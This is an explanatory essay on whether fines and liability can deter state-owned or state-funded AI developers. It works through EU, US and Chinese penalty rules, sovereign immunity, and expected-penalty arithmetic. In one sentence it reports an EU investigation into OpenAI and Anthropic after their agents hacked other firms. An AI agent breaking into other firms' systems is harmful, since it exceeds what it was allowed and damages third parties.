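# Whether liability and fines can deter state-backed AI developers that do not seek profit

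## How penalties are meant to work, and which AI developers are state-backed

Liability and fines are both meant to deter harm by making it expensive. Liability lets people injured by a product or activity sue whoever caused the injury and collect damages. Fines go to the government, usually after a regulator or court finds that someone broke a rule. Lawyers and lawmakers who want to use these tools on artificial intelligence (AI) expect developers to test their models more thoroughly before release if they might have to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* makes the typical argument that the prospect of paying gives a company a direct financial reason to look for risks early. Such arguments are nearly always about companies, but governments also own, fund and direct organisations that build AI models, and many of these care more about scientific standing or national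 capability than about earnings.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a strong advocate of liability, called it "a weak tool for influencing the conduct of governmental actors" in *The limits of liability* (2024). He argued that many governments are immune from lawsuits by default and that new legislation will often exempt them. Even if a government gave up its immunity, he argued, little would change, because officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. He concluded that liability would do little if states nationalised the leading AI laboratories, and that it would poorly constrain officials' own use of AI even if they did not.

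Either reason could fail while the other holds. A legislature can waive immunity, and many countries already make exceptions for a state's commercial dealings. The point about officials would still apply after such reforms, but it is the weaker of the two. Weil asserted it without evidence, and a large fine can become a political problem for a minister who has to explain it. The head of a state-owned bank, who has a profit target, may not think like an official at all.

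Weil's case for liability centres on companies, not governments. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, published in the same month as the first essay, Weil (2024) repeated that private lawsuits "start to break down" under nationalisation, and added that most administrative regulation has the same problem. A regulator's fine therefore does not avoid it. Weil (2025) argued from companies' incentives throughout *The Case for AI Liability*, and the three legal changes that Weil (2026) proposed in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* are also meant to make AI companies answer for their systems.

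According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all assume a commercial operator, an assumption that fails when a state runs the system. The paper is about states attacking hospitals and power grids, which is the extreme case. By contrast, a chatbot that a state-owned bank sells to customers is a commercial product.

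### The arithmetic of a penalty

The usual account of how a penalty changes conduct comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the person's utility function. Then

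*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

For someone indifferent to risk, utility tracks money one for one, and the right-hand side shrinks to *Y* − *p* × *f*. Now let the offence be the skipping of a precaution. What the developer gains by skipping is the cost it saves, *c*. Writing *F* for the penalty, skipping pays when *c* is larger than *p* × *F*, so the developer takes the precaution when

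*c* < *p* × *F*

The product *p* × *F* is the expected penalty.

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to run another round of safety tests before releasing a model. The tests cost 10 million euros, and the developer expects them to cut its probability of paying a penalty *F* from 0.4 to zero. They save the developer money only if 0.4 × *F* exceeds 10 million, which means a penalty above 25 million. A penalty of 20 million has an expected cost of 8 million, so the developer skips the tests, while a penalty of 50 million has an expected cost of 20 million, so it runs them.

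The figure of 0.4 multiplies the probabilities that something goes wrong, that someone notices and brings a case, that the court or regulator finds against the developer, and that the penalty is collected. A low probability at any step lowers the whole figure. If the developer keeps its assets abroad and only one judgment in four is collected, *p* falls to 0.1 and the penalty must exceed 100 million. Weil gave a more ordinary example in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He found that China's liability rules resemble the American ones in structure, but that fewer lawyers there work for a share of the winnings and fewer injured people sue.

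Deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks a penalty is. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) made this point in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. They also showed that mistaken findings of guilt weaken deterrence, as mistaken acquittals do, because they narrow the gap between the expected penalties for behaving well and behaving badly. This matters for a foreign developer. Suppose it believes that regulators abroad will penalise it with probability 0.2 even if it runs the tests. The tests then reduce its risk from 0.4 to 0.2, and the penalty needed to make them worthwhile doubles to 50 million.

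Polinsky and Shavell also gave the textbook formula for the size of a fine, which is the harm divided by the probability of paying. If the untested model would cause 40 million euros of harm, the right fine is 100 million, because a 0.4 probability of paying it makes the expected fine equal to the harm. With a smaller fine, the developer might still take this precaution, but it would ignore others that are worth their cost.

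Dividing by *p* works only while the developer can pay. Some harms would bankrupt any company, or be so disruptive that no court could collect. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers 100,000 dollars of harm, or 10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing a trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars, so each victim collects a further 20 million in punitive damages. The scheme raises *F* in cases where a court can collect, to make up for penalties that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. It has no effect on a defendant for whom *p* is zero even in small cases.

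Some scholars doubt that the threat of liability works well even on companies. The tort scholar Ramakrishnan argues that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends largely on developers to find them. A laboratory that has not investigated a danger has less evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. The objection applies equally to a public laboratory that can be sued.

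Becker's condition does not require the offender to want money. He defined the gain as income "monetary plus psychic", and held that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. Suppose the tests also delay the release by three months, and the developer's leaders would pay 30 million euros to avoid the delay because being first is the purpose of the programme. Skipping the tests is now worth 40 million to them, and the penalty must exceed 100 million. A mission can therefore greatly increase the penalty needed without making penalties useless. Penalties become useless if no sum would make the leaders accept the delay, or if paying does not affect anything they care about, as when the government refills the budget.

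Weil's two reasons affect different parts of the formula. Immunity pushes *p* towards zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter. Officials' indifference leaves *p* unchanged but reduces the share of *F* that matters to the people making decisions. A larger penalty might in principle offset that reduction.

### Paying victims and stopping the developer

Deterrence means changing conduct through the prospect of a penalty, and it is easily confused with compensation. Suppose the untested model does its 40 million euros of harm and a government fund pays the victims in full. The developer has paid nothing, so it has as much reason as before to skip the next round of tests. Weil makes a similar complaint about the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to the cap. He thinks it is a sensible model only if you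 see liability chiefly as a way to compensate victims.

For state-backed developers, liability may well compensate victims without deterring harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports wide scholarly support for paying victims of AI without proof of fault, alongside a worry that state funding would leave the public bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. Few scholars want the state to underwrite such schemes entirely, except where it is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits from it, as in state-led deployment of AI. A government that paid for harm done by its own laboratory would therefore be doing what these scholars recommend, but whether the laboratory became more careful would depend on what happened inside the government afterwards.

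Incapacitation prevents conduct by removing the means for it, whatever the offender wants. Prison is the obvious example, but Polinsky and Shavell also count the loss of a driving licence and of a business's right to operate in a market. Incapacitation is attractive against offenders who are hard to deter because the right severity does not depend on the chance of catching them, and a heavy sanction can make sense even if the threat of it would not change their behaviour. An order barring a model from a country's market deters a developer that wants that market, but it incapacitates the developer only within that country, since the developer can go on training and using the model at home.

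### Four kinds of state-backed developer

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists several ways states help AI developers: subsidies, research grants, priority access to chips and energy, protection from antitrust cases and promotion as national champions. Almost every large AI company gets some of this help, so help alone does not make a developer state-backed. For the purpose of penalties, a developer is state-backed if a government owns it, provides most of its money or directs its work. These developers differ in where their money comes from, what they sell and who chooses their leaders.

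Government laboratories are the least like businesses. The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, which has trained language models for science on its own supercomputer. Congress supplies most of the money. The laboratories do some paid work for other agencies and firms, and license some inventions, but they do not depend on sales. A contractor, often a university or a company set up by universities, runs each laboratory day to day, with one exception, and picks its director with the department's approval. A claimant therefore faces both the government that owns the laboratory and the private body that operates it. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of principals and agents suggests that if the agent cannot pay a fine, the two together escape part of it, so the fine should fall on the principal. Here the principal is the state, which may be immune.

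State-funded institutes are a little further removed from ministries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence began in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the city government, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020. Both release free open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, answers to a government research council. In 2023 it dropped the royalty it had initially required from Falcon's commercial users, which is hard to explain if it was seeking revenue. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the Apertus model, released in 2025, with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss government funds most of the three institutions' work and appoints the presidents of both universities.

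State-owned enterprises support themselves with commercial income. The clearest example is Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the maker of the GigaChat models. The Russian state owns half the shares plus one, which gives it control of the board. The bank made a profit of 1.7 trillion rubles (about 21 billion dollars) in 2025, the highest of any Russian company, according to Черников's *Сбер заработал 1,7 трлн ₽ за 2025 год* (2026). Much of its interest in AI is commercial. Its first deputy chairman forecast that AI would bring in about 500 billion rubles in 2026, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). Сухоруков's *1,5 трлн рублей от ИИ, инвестиции в продление жизни, продажа активов* (2026) reports that the bank's head, Herman Gref, told investors in November that AI had earned about 1.5 trillion rubles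 over three years, and spoke of giving up unprofitable assets.

Sberbank also has a national role. President Vladimir Putin has called it Russia's leader in sovereign AI platforms, according to ПРАЙМ's *Путин* (2026). In Ведомости's *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок* (2026), the bank describes open models as an instrument of influence on the world market and compares building a foundation model to a nuclear or space programme. A fine would affect Sberbank, which watches its finances closely, but its controlling shareholder might think the influence worth the fine.

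Companies with state investors are the hardest to classify. Zhipu, a Beijing firm that grew out of Tsinghua University, sells access to its models and custom systems to businesses and public bodies. City investment funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in 2025 alongside private investors, but its founders run the company. Minority state shareholders do not make it a government body. It is state-backed in the full sense only if those shareholders, or the authorities behind them, direct what it does, and outsiders can rarely establish this.

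State backing and indifference to profit are thus separate properties, and each occurs without the other.

| | Earnings come first | Another goal comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **State-backed** | Sberbank; Zhipu, if the state directs it | US national laboratories, Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Technology Innovation Institute, Apertus |
| **Not state-backed** | Google, Meta | Safe Superintelligence |

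The bottom right-hand cell shows that private laboratories can also have weak commercial incentives. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars on a plan to release nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than people. Its investors presumably want a return eventually, but for years it may have no sales to lose and no customers to sue it. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Weil appeared, worried that heavier liability would push more laboratories to keep their models in-house. Weil conceded that the objection has force, but replied that harm from internal use could still lead to lawsuits, and that the law could require insurance before a laboratory trains a model or uses it internally. The laboratory would then pay premiums before anyone was harmed. The same requirement could apply to a public laboratory that never sells anything, unless its government exempts it.

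## What AI laws can impose on a developer with little or no revenue

Lawmakers usually scale fines on AI developers to the size of the business, because a sum that would ruin a start-up would make little difference to a firm with billions in sales. This works badly for developers that sell little or nothing, which either face a fixed maximum instead or fall outside the penalty rules altogether.

### EU fines on model developers

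Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks, such as a large language model) up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Public authorities and agencies count as providers, whether or not they charge for the model.

The developer in the earlier example could spend 10 million euros on tests to cut its probability of paying a penalty from 0.4 to zero. A firm with 10 billion euros of turnover faces a maximum fine of 300 million and an expected penalty of 120 million, so it runs the tests. An institute with no turnover faces a maximum of 15 million and an expected penalty of 6 million, so skipping the tests is cheaper. The institute would run them only if it thought its chance of paying the maximum without them was above two in three.

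This gap comes from revenue, not ownership. The break-even penalty of 25 million euros is 3 percent of 833 million, so any developer with a smaller turnover would skip compliance. A private start-up with 400 million euros in sales faces the same maximum fine of 15 million euros as a government laboratory with none. Sberbank's turnover must be larger than its 21 billion dollar profit, so its maximum fine would exceed 600 million dollars.

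These figures all assume the maximum fine. The Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so the expected penalty for the institute is probably well below 6 million.

The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. In October, Euronews reported that incidents at AI laboratories had led to the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) wrote that the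 AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such hacks.

The European Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026. The procedure takes time, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing before any fine. Both known targets are companies with large sales, so the investigation will not show how the Commission would treat a public institute.

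### EU fines on AI systems and public bodies

A separate set of fines covers AI systems, finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applicants. National authorities impose most of them. *Article 99* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum at 35 million euros for banned practices, 15 million for most other breaches and 7.5 million for misleading the authorities. For an "undertaking", the maximum is 7, 3 or 1 percent of turnover, respectively, if that is higher.

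In EU law, an undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, regardless of its legal form or how it is financed. A public institute that sells access to its chatbot is therefore an undertaking. An institute that only does independent research and gives away the results probably is not, because the Commission's rules on state aid treat that work as non-economic. The fine limit based on a percentage of turnover would then not apply to it.

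Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower of the two figures. An institute with 2 million euros of licensing income would face a maximum of 60,000 euros for most breaches, instead of the fixed sum of 15 million. A state-owned institute may not qualify for this lower maximum. The EU's standard definition of a small enterprise generally excludes any in which public bodies control 25 percent or more, but that exclusion is in Article 3 of the definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, refers only to Article 2, which sets the limits on staff and turnover. A recital in the same regulation refers to the whole definition, so a court might well apply the exclusion anyway. Model providers fined under Article 101 do not get the lower maximum.

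Each member state also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies established on its territory, under Article 99(8), which the July amendments did not change. Data protection law gave member states the same choice in 2018. Germany ruled out fines on public authorities, France exempted the state itself, and Ireland capped fines at 1 million euros for public bodies that are not acting as businesses. Under the Irish cap, the expected penalty in the example would be 400,000 euros.

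Under the EU AI Act, a member state can exempt only its own public bodies from fines, so it could spare its ministries and still fine Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, has no such exemption. A member state therefore cannot protect its national laboratory from those fines.

EU lawmakers set the lowest fine limits for the EU's own institutions. Article 100 of the EU AI Act allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine them up to 1.5 million euros for banned practices and 750,000 euros for other breaches. The fine must not affect the institution's effective operation, and the money goes into the general budget of the Union, which funds most of these bodies. If the developer in the example were an EU agency, its expected penalty for an ordinary breach would be at most 300,000 euros, compared with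 10 million euros for the tests.

The July amendments added one penalty that might work better. The AI Office can now charge developers it supervises, mainly those that build a system on their own model, a daily sum until they comply. The limit is 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. For a public institute, that limit depends on whether grants count as income. If they do, an institute with a yearly grant of 100 million euros would owe up to about 13,700 euros a day, or 5 million over a year. If only sales count, an institute with no sales would owe nothing.

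For now, authorities can use the Article 99 fines mainly against banned practices and transparency failures. The European Union postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that decide on jobs or benefits, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### Whose turnover counts when the state is the owner

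An institute with no sales may have an owner that controls companies with large sales. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, including the parent company, and it may well read the AI Act the same way. If the parent is a state, however, its tax revenue does not count as turnover. Competition law, where the concept of turnover comes from, counts a subsidy only if it is directly linked to the sale of the recipient's products.

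The closest precedent is in merger control. EU merger rules treat two state-owned companies as separate if each has an independent power of decision. In 2016 the Commission reviewed a plan by the French utility EDF and China General Nuclear to build nuclear power stations in Britain. It concluded that China General Nuclear did not decide independently of the agency that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises, so it added together the turnover of the energy enterprises under that agency.

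On that reasoning, a laboratory inside a state-owned group with 10 billion euros of turnover would face a maximum fine of 300 million euros instead of 15 million, and its expected penalty would rise from 6 million to 120 million. Zhipu's maximum would probably depend only on its own sales unless its state investors control it. A laboratory that a ministry funds directly would still face a maximum of 15 million, because the ministry sells nothing. A government can therefore keep the maximum low by funding its laboratory from the budget, and it would have other reasons to do so.

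### Uses and releases outside the AI Act

The EU AI Act does not cover some state-backed developers' systems, whatever the developer's turnover. *Article 2* excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Recital 24* confirms that this applies to both public and private entities, so a defence contractor's systems can be excluded as well as an army laboratory's. A system that also serves civilian users stays within the Act. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and other laws may narrow the exception further.

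Article 2 also excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a release. A laboratory that trains a model for its own scientists and does not share it outside the laboratory has no duties under the Act, so the Commission has no grounds to fine it. This exclusion probably matters more for public laboratories than the military exclusion does, because most of them mainly do research.

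Publishing a model can bring its developer under the EU AI Act, but perhaps not always. The Act applies to developers that make a model available "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge. Under the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, a non-profit body can meet this test, depending on how regularly it supplies products and what it intends. An institute that releases new models every few months, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does, is more likely to meet it than a university that posts one model alongside a paper.

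The EU AI Act also exempts open-source developers from some duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four such provisions, and the European Commission confirms that qualifying models are exempt from the duty to document certain information. Their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions do not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion words or word fragments, falls below that threshold at roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Commission could therefore fine the Swiss institutions that developed it for little beyond breaching the two remaining duties or failing to answer its questions.

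The EU AI Act covers providers wherever they are established. It excludes foreign public authorities only when they use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, which implies that it otherwise covers them. This does not settle whether they can plead immunity.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or data loss without proving the manufacturer was at fault, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The EU never adopted the separate AI Liability Directive the Commission had proposed, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

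Damages depend on the victims' losses, not the defendant's sales, so they suit a developer without revenue better than fines do. If the institute has the same 0.4 chance of paying for the 40 million euros of harm in the example, its expected liability is 16 million. That makes the tests worth running, whereas the AI Act's 15 million fine was too small to justify them. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses. If these make up half of the harm, the expected liability falls to 8 million and the institute skips the tests again.

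Public funding alone is no defence against product liability. In 2001 the Court of Justice ruled that the older rules applied to the owner of a Danish hospital that had made a defective fluid for preserving a donor kidney, even though taxes paid for the whole service. The new directive takes the same position in its recitals. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which covers much of what public AI institutes release. If a company builds such a model into a product it sells, the company, not the institute, is liable for the defect. The company then has a reason to test the model but is less able than the institute to fix it.

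### American and Chinese penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. A state-funded laboratory with no sales would therefore have some of the duties but face none of the penalties. A big university with a hospital takes in far more than 500 million dollars, so it could face penalties, but no university is known to have trained a model with that much computation.

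New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on computing power for training. It exempted academic research by accredited colleges and universities, and allowed penalties of 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The revised law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's revenue threshold and cuts the penalties to 1 million and 3 million. The first version could have covered a state-funded foundation that spent a billion dollars on training and sold nothing, but the revised law does not.

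These sums are small even for a rich company. A 40% chance of paying $1 million is an expected cost of $400,000, which would not persuade a company to spend $10 million on tests. Both laws rely more on disclosure than on penalties, and disclosure can matter to a public laboratory that cares about its scientific reputation.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, although none was law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Each bill's effect on a federal laboratory would depend on whether "developer" includes the government. If it does, the Commerce Department would be restraining the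 Department of Energy, which answers to the same president. If it does not, the company that operates the laboratory might still be covered.

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no fines of their own. An earlier draft included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final text refers regulators to existing laws and otherwise lets them issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and do not cover research institutions that develop models without offering such a service.

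The existing laws can be much harsher. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about 6 million euros) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can also fine the responsible managers and bar them from senior posts. For government organs, the law replaces the fine with an order from a higher authority and discipline for the officials responsible. Chinese lawmakers made officials personally accountable where a fine would only move public money, which is close to what Weil's argument about officials' incentives would recommend. This approach depends on superiors being willing to enforce the rule against their own subordinates.

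### Do these penalties favour state-backed rivals?

Penalties that change only commercial firms' behaviour may help the developers they do not deter. In the running example, the firm spends 10 million euros on tests and releases its model three months later, while the institute skips the tests and releases at once. The law may therefore move some of the firm's customers to the institute's untested model. The argument is strongest when the rival is a foreign state's laboratory, because the firm's own government also loses ground to a competitor it cannot regulate.

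Much of the policy debate does not address this problem because it focuses on companies. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, illustrates the harm AI can do with incidents involving Amazon, Air Canada, a Chevrolet dealership, OpenAI and the maker of the coding assistant Cursor. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who accept oversight by private, government-licensed certifiers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That might help firms compete, but a state-backed rival that nobody can sue would not need the protection, so it would have no reason to seek certification.

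The burden on the firm is arguably small. Tests costing 10 million euros are 0.1 percent of its turnover, and customers such as banks and hospitals may prefer a tested model. The three-month delay is harder to dismiss. A foreign rival has to follow the same law if it wants the same customers, at least in the EU, but the institute's maximum fine is still one-twentieth of the firm's, and collecting it abroad may be impossible.

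Lost customers also undo less of the law's benefit than the argument suggests. Suppose the firm's tests prevent all 40 million euros of harm, and a quarter of its users leave for the institute. If the institute's model is as harmful per user as the firm's untested one, 10 million euros of harm returns and the law still prevents 30 million. Total harm rises only if the institute's model is more than four times as harmful per user as the firm's untested one. This reasoning fails for harms that do not grow with the number of users, such as a dangerous capability that spreads once anyone has released it. Slowing the careful developer could increase those harms even if no customer moves.

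Lawmakers could also remove the advantage by raising penalties on state-backed developers instead of lowering them on firms. In the example, a fixed maximum above 25 million euros would make the institute run the tests if it pays its own fines. The same maximum would also apply to private start-ups and would bankrupt some of them. A threshold based on spending, like the one New York dropped, would separate a well-funded laboratory from a small company more accurately than one based on revenue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has recommended since 2021 that governments keep competition neutral between state-owned and private businesses, and this recommendation would support such a change.

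No legislature can impose such measures on a laboratory outside its jurisdiction, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests that shared liability rules are unlikely while governments see AI as a race. Exempting domestic firms in response would restore equal treatment, but the people injured by their models would bear the cost.

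## When a state-backed developer can be sued

A developer pays damages or a fine only if a court or regulator has power over it. Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent or a legal exception, can remove that power even if a model was unsafe. Many countries now protect only a state's public acts and let people sue over its commercial dealings. State-backed AI laboratories are hard to classify under this rule because some supply the same products as private firms without trying to make money from them.

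The US rules are in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which American courts have applied to foreign railways, oil companies, banks and air forces. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2018), a guide for judges, describes three steps in a case. First, the developer shows that it counts as a foreign state, which makes it presumptively immune. The person suing then produces evidence that one of the Act's exceptions applies. The developer must then persuade the judge that the exception does not apply. Judges try to settle immunity early and allow only limited evidence-gathering. Most federal appeals courts let a developer that loses on immunity appeal immediately.

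Courts can take years to decide whether a state-owned company is immune from suit. Exxon sued Cuban state companies in May 2019 over property that Cuba had seized, and the Supreme Court did not decide the main immunity question until June 2026, when it sent the case back to the lower courts.

The Act also applies when a government brings the civil case, as Missouri did when it sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic and won a judgment. California's attorney general would therefore face the same obstacle in seeking a penalty under SB 53 from a foreign state's laboratory. The Act does not cover criminal cases, so the Supreme Court held in 2023 that it did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from prosecution.

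### Which developers count as a foreign state

The Act protects a state's "agency or instrumentality" as well as the state itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2023), an agency or instrumentality is a separate legal person that is either an "organ" of a government or majority-owned by one. It cannot be an American citizen or be created under a third country's law, so a Delaware company that an institute sets up to sell its model is not immune.

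The word "organ" matters most for institutes, which usually have no shareholders. To decide whether a body is an organ, courts look at how and why the government created it, how much the government supervises and funds it, whether the government requires it to hire public employees, and what status it has under national law. The two Swiss federal universities behind Apertus would probably qualify, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence might.

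Whether a company counts as an instrumentality of a foreign state depends on who owns it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), farm workers from four Latin American countries said a pesticide had injured them. Two companies in the case claimed to be instrumentalities of Israel, which had owned them through other companies. The court held that only a state's direct ownership of a majority of the shares counts. Israel's control over the companies made no difference, because control and ownership "are distinct concepts".

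Sberbank therefore qualifies if the Russian government itself holds the majority stake, but a subsidiary that Sberbank set up to run GigaChat would not qualify through ownership. Zhipu, which has only minority state investors, would not qualify that way either, even if officials directed everything it did. A laboratory inside a state-owned group might face a much higher maximum fine in the EU because of the group's turnover, and could lose its immunity in the United States because it is owned through the group. The laboratory could still argue that it is an organ of the state, and one appeals court has held that a company two tiers below a Canadian provincial government could be one.

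*Dole* also held that immunity depends on whether the state owns the company when someone files the suit, not when the harm occurred. The two companies would have lost on this point too, because Israel had sold its interest before the filing. Under this rule, a government could apparently give a developer immunity for an accident by nationalising it afterwards but before the first lawsuit.

Ministries and armed forces count as the state itself, not as agencies. Under the U.S. Code (2010), courts can award punitive damages against an agency but, outside terrorism cases, not against the state. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses could therefore apply to a foreign state's research institute but not to a laboratory inside its defence ministry. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that individual officials are not "foreign states", so a victim could sue a laboratory's director personally,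 but common-law rules would probably protect the director for official acts.

### Commercial activity

The exception that matters most for AI is the one for commercial activity. It removes immunity if the claim is based on one of the following:

- a commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States
- an act in the United States connected with the state's commercial activity elsewhere
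- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a "direct effect" in the United States

Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), after Argentina had put off payments on government bonds. Argentina argued that it had issued the bonds to deal with a currency crisis, not to make a profit. The court replied that private parties issue bonds too, and that the state's actions matter, "whatever the motive behind them". By the same reasoning, a contract to buy army boots or bullets is commercial.

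Lower courts have applied this principle broadly. A Russian state company sold uranium from dismantled nuclear warheads to an American firm and argued that it was controlling the supply of a dangerous material, which no private company could do. An appeals court still treated the sale as ordinary commerce. A laboratory that sells access to its model has a weaker argument than the uranium company, because private companies such as OpenAI and Google sell the same thing. Its sales would count as commerce even if its real aim were national prestige or it sold below cost.

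Some activities count as public whatever form they take. Courts have found that the exception does not cover policing, market regulation, the seizure of property or the provision of health care to a country's residents. A government that gave its own citizens a free AI tutor might also be immune if the tutor harmed an American student living in that country.

Many claims fail even though the state was doing business. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a Saudi hospital had recruited an American engineer in the United States. He said that after he reported safety hazards, Saudi police arrested and tortured him. His claim failed because the Supreme Court held that it was based on the conduct of the police, and policing is a public power. The Court did not decide whether recruiting and employing him was commercial.

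In *OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015), a Californian bought a rail pass online from a travel agent in Massachusetts and was seriously injured when she fell under a train in Austria. She sued the Austrian state railway, arguing that her claim was based on the sale of the pass. The court disagreed because the sale alone was not wrongful and the core of her case was what happened on the platform in Innsbruck.

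The requirement of a "direct effect" also excludes many claims. The effect must follow "as an immediate consequence" of what the state did, although it need not be large or foreseeable. An American's financial loss or physical injury is not enough on its own, and courts disagree about what else a claimant must show.

### Harm outside commerce

A separate exception covers injury, death and property damage from wrongful acts that are not commercial. It was written with traffic accidents in mind, and two of its exclusions matter for AI. The first is for claims over a "discretionary function", which roughly means a policy choice. The second is for claims over libel, misrepresentation or deceit, which would rule out many complaints about false statements from a chatbot.

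The exception also requires the whole wrongful act to take place in the United States. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an Ethiopian refugee living in Maryland opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, spyware that reported his computer activity to a server in Ethiopia. The appeals court dismissed his case because people abroad had written the program and formed the intention to spy on him. By that reasoning, the exception covers almost no harm that a foreign laboratory causes remotely.

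### Three laboratories in an American court

In the running example, the developer's expected liability is 16 million euros and the tests cost 10 million. If the developer is a foreign state institute that might also escape liability through immunity, the tests are worth running only if it thinks there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that its immunity claim will fail.

Suppose first that the institute sells access to American hospitals and the model's faulty dosing advice injures patients in Ohio. Those sales are commercial activity in the United States. The institute would probably rely on *Sachs* and argue that the real fault was its decision at home to skip the tests. That argument is weaker here than it was for the railway, because the hospitals bought the faulty product itself and the injuries happened in the United States. Even if the judge accepted it, the patients could argue that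 the decision abroad had a direct effect in Ohio. The institute's chance of losing seems well above 62.5 percent, so the threat of liability should deter it about as much as it would a private firm.

Suppose the same institute posts its model's weights online for free, and someone in Ohio uses them to harm another person. Private companies such as Meta also release open weights, which suggests the act is commercial by nature. But courts have held that a donation to charity may not be commercial, and a free release resembles a gift. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute may have strengthened its position in such a lawsuit when it stopped charging royalties for Falcon in 2023.

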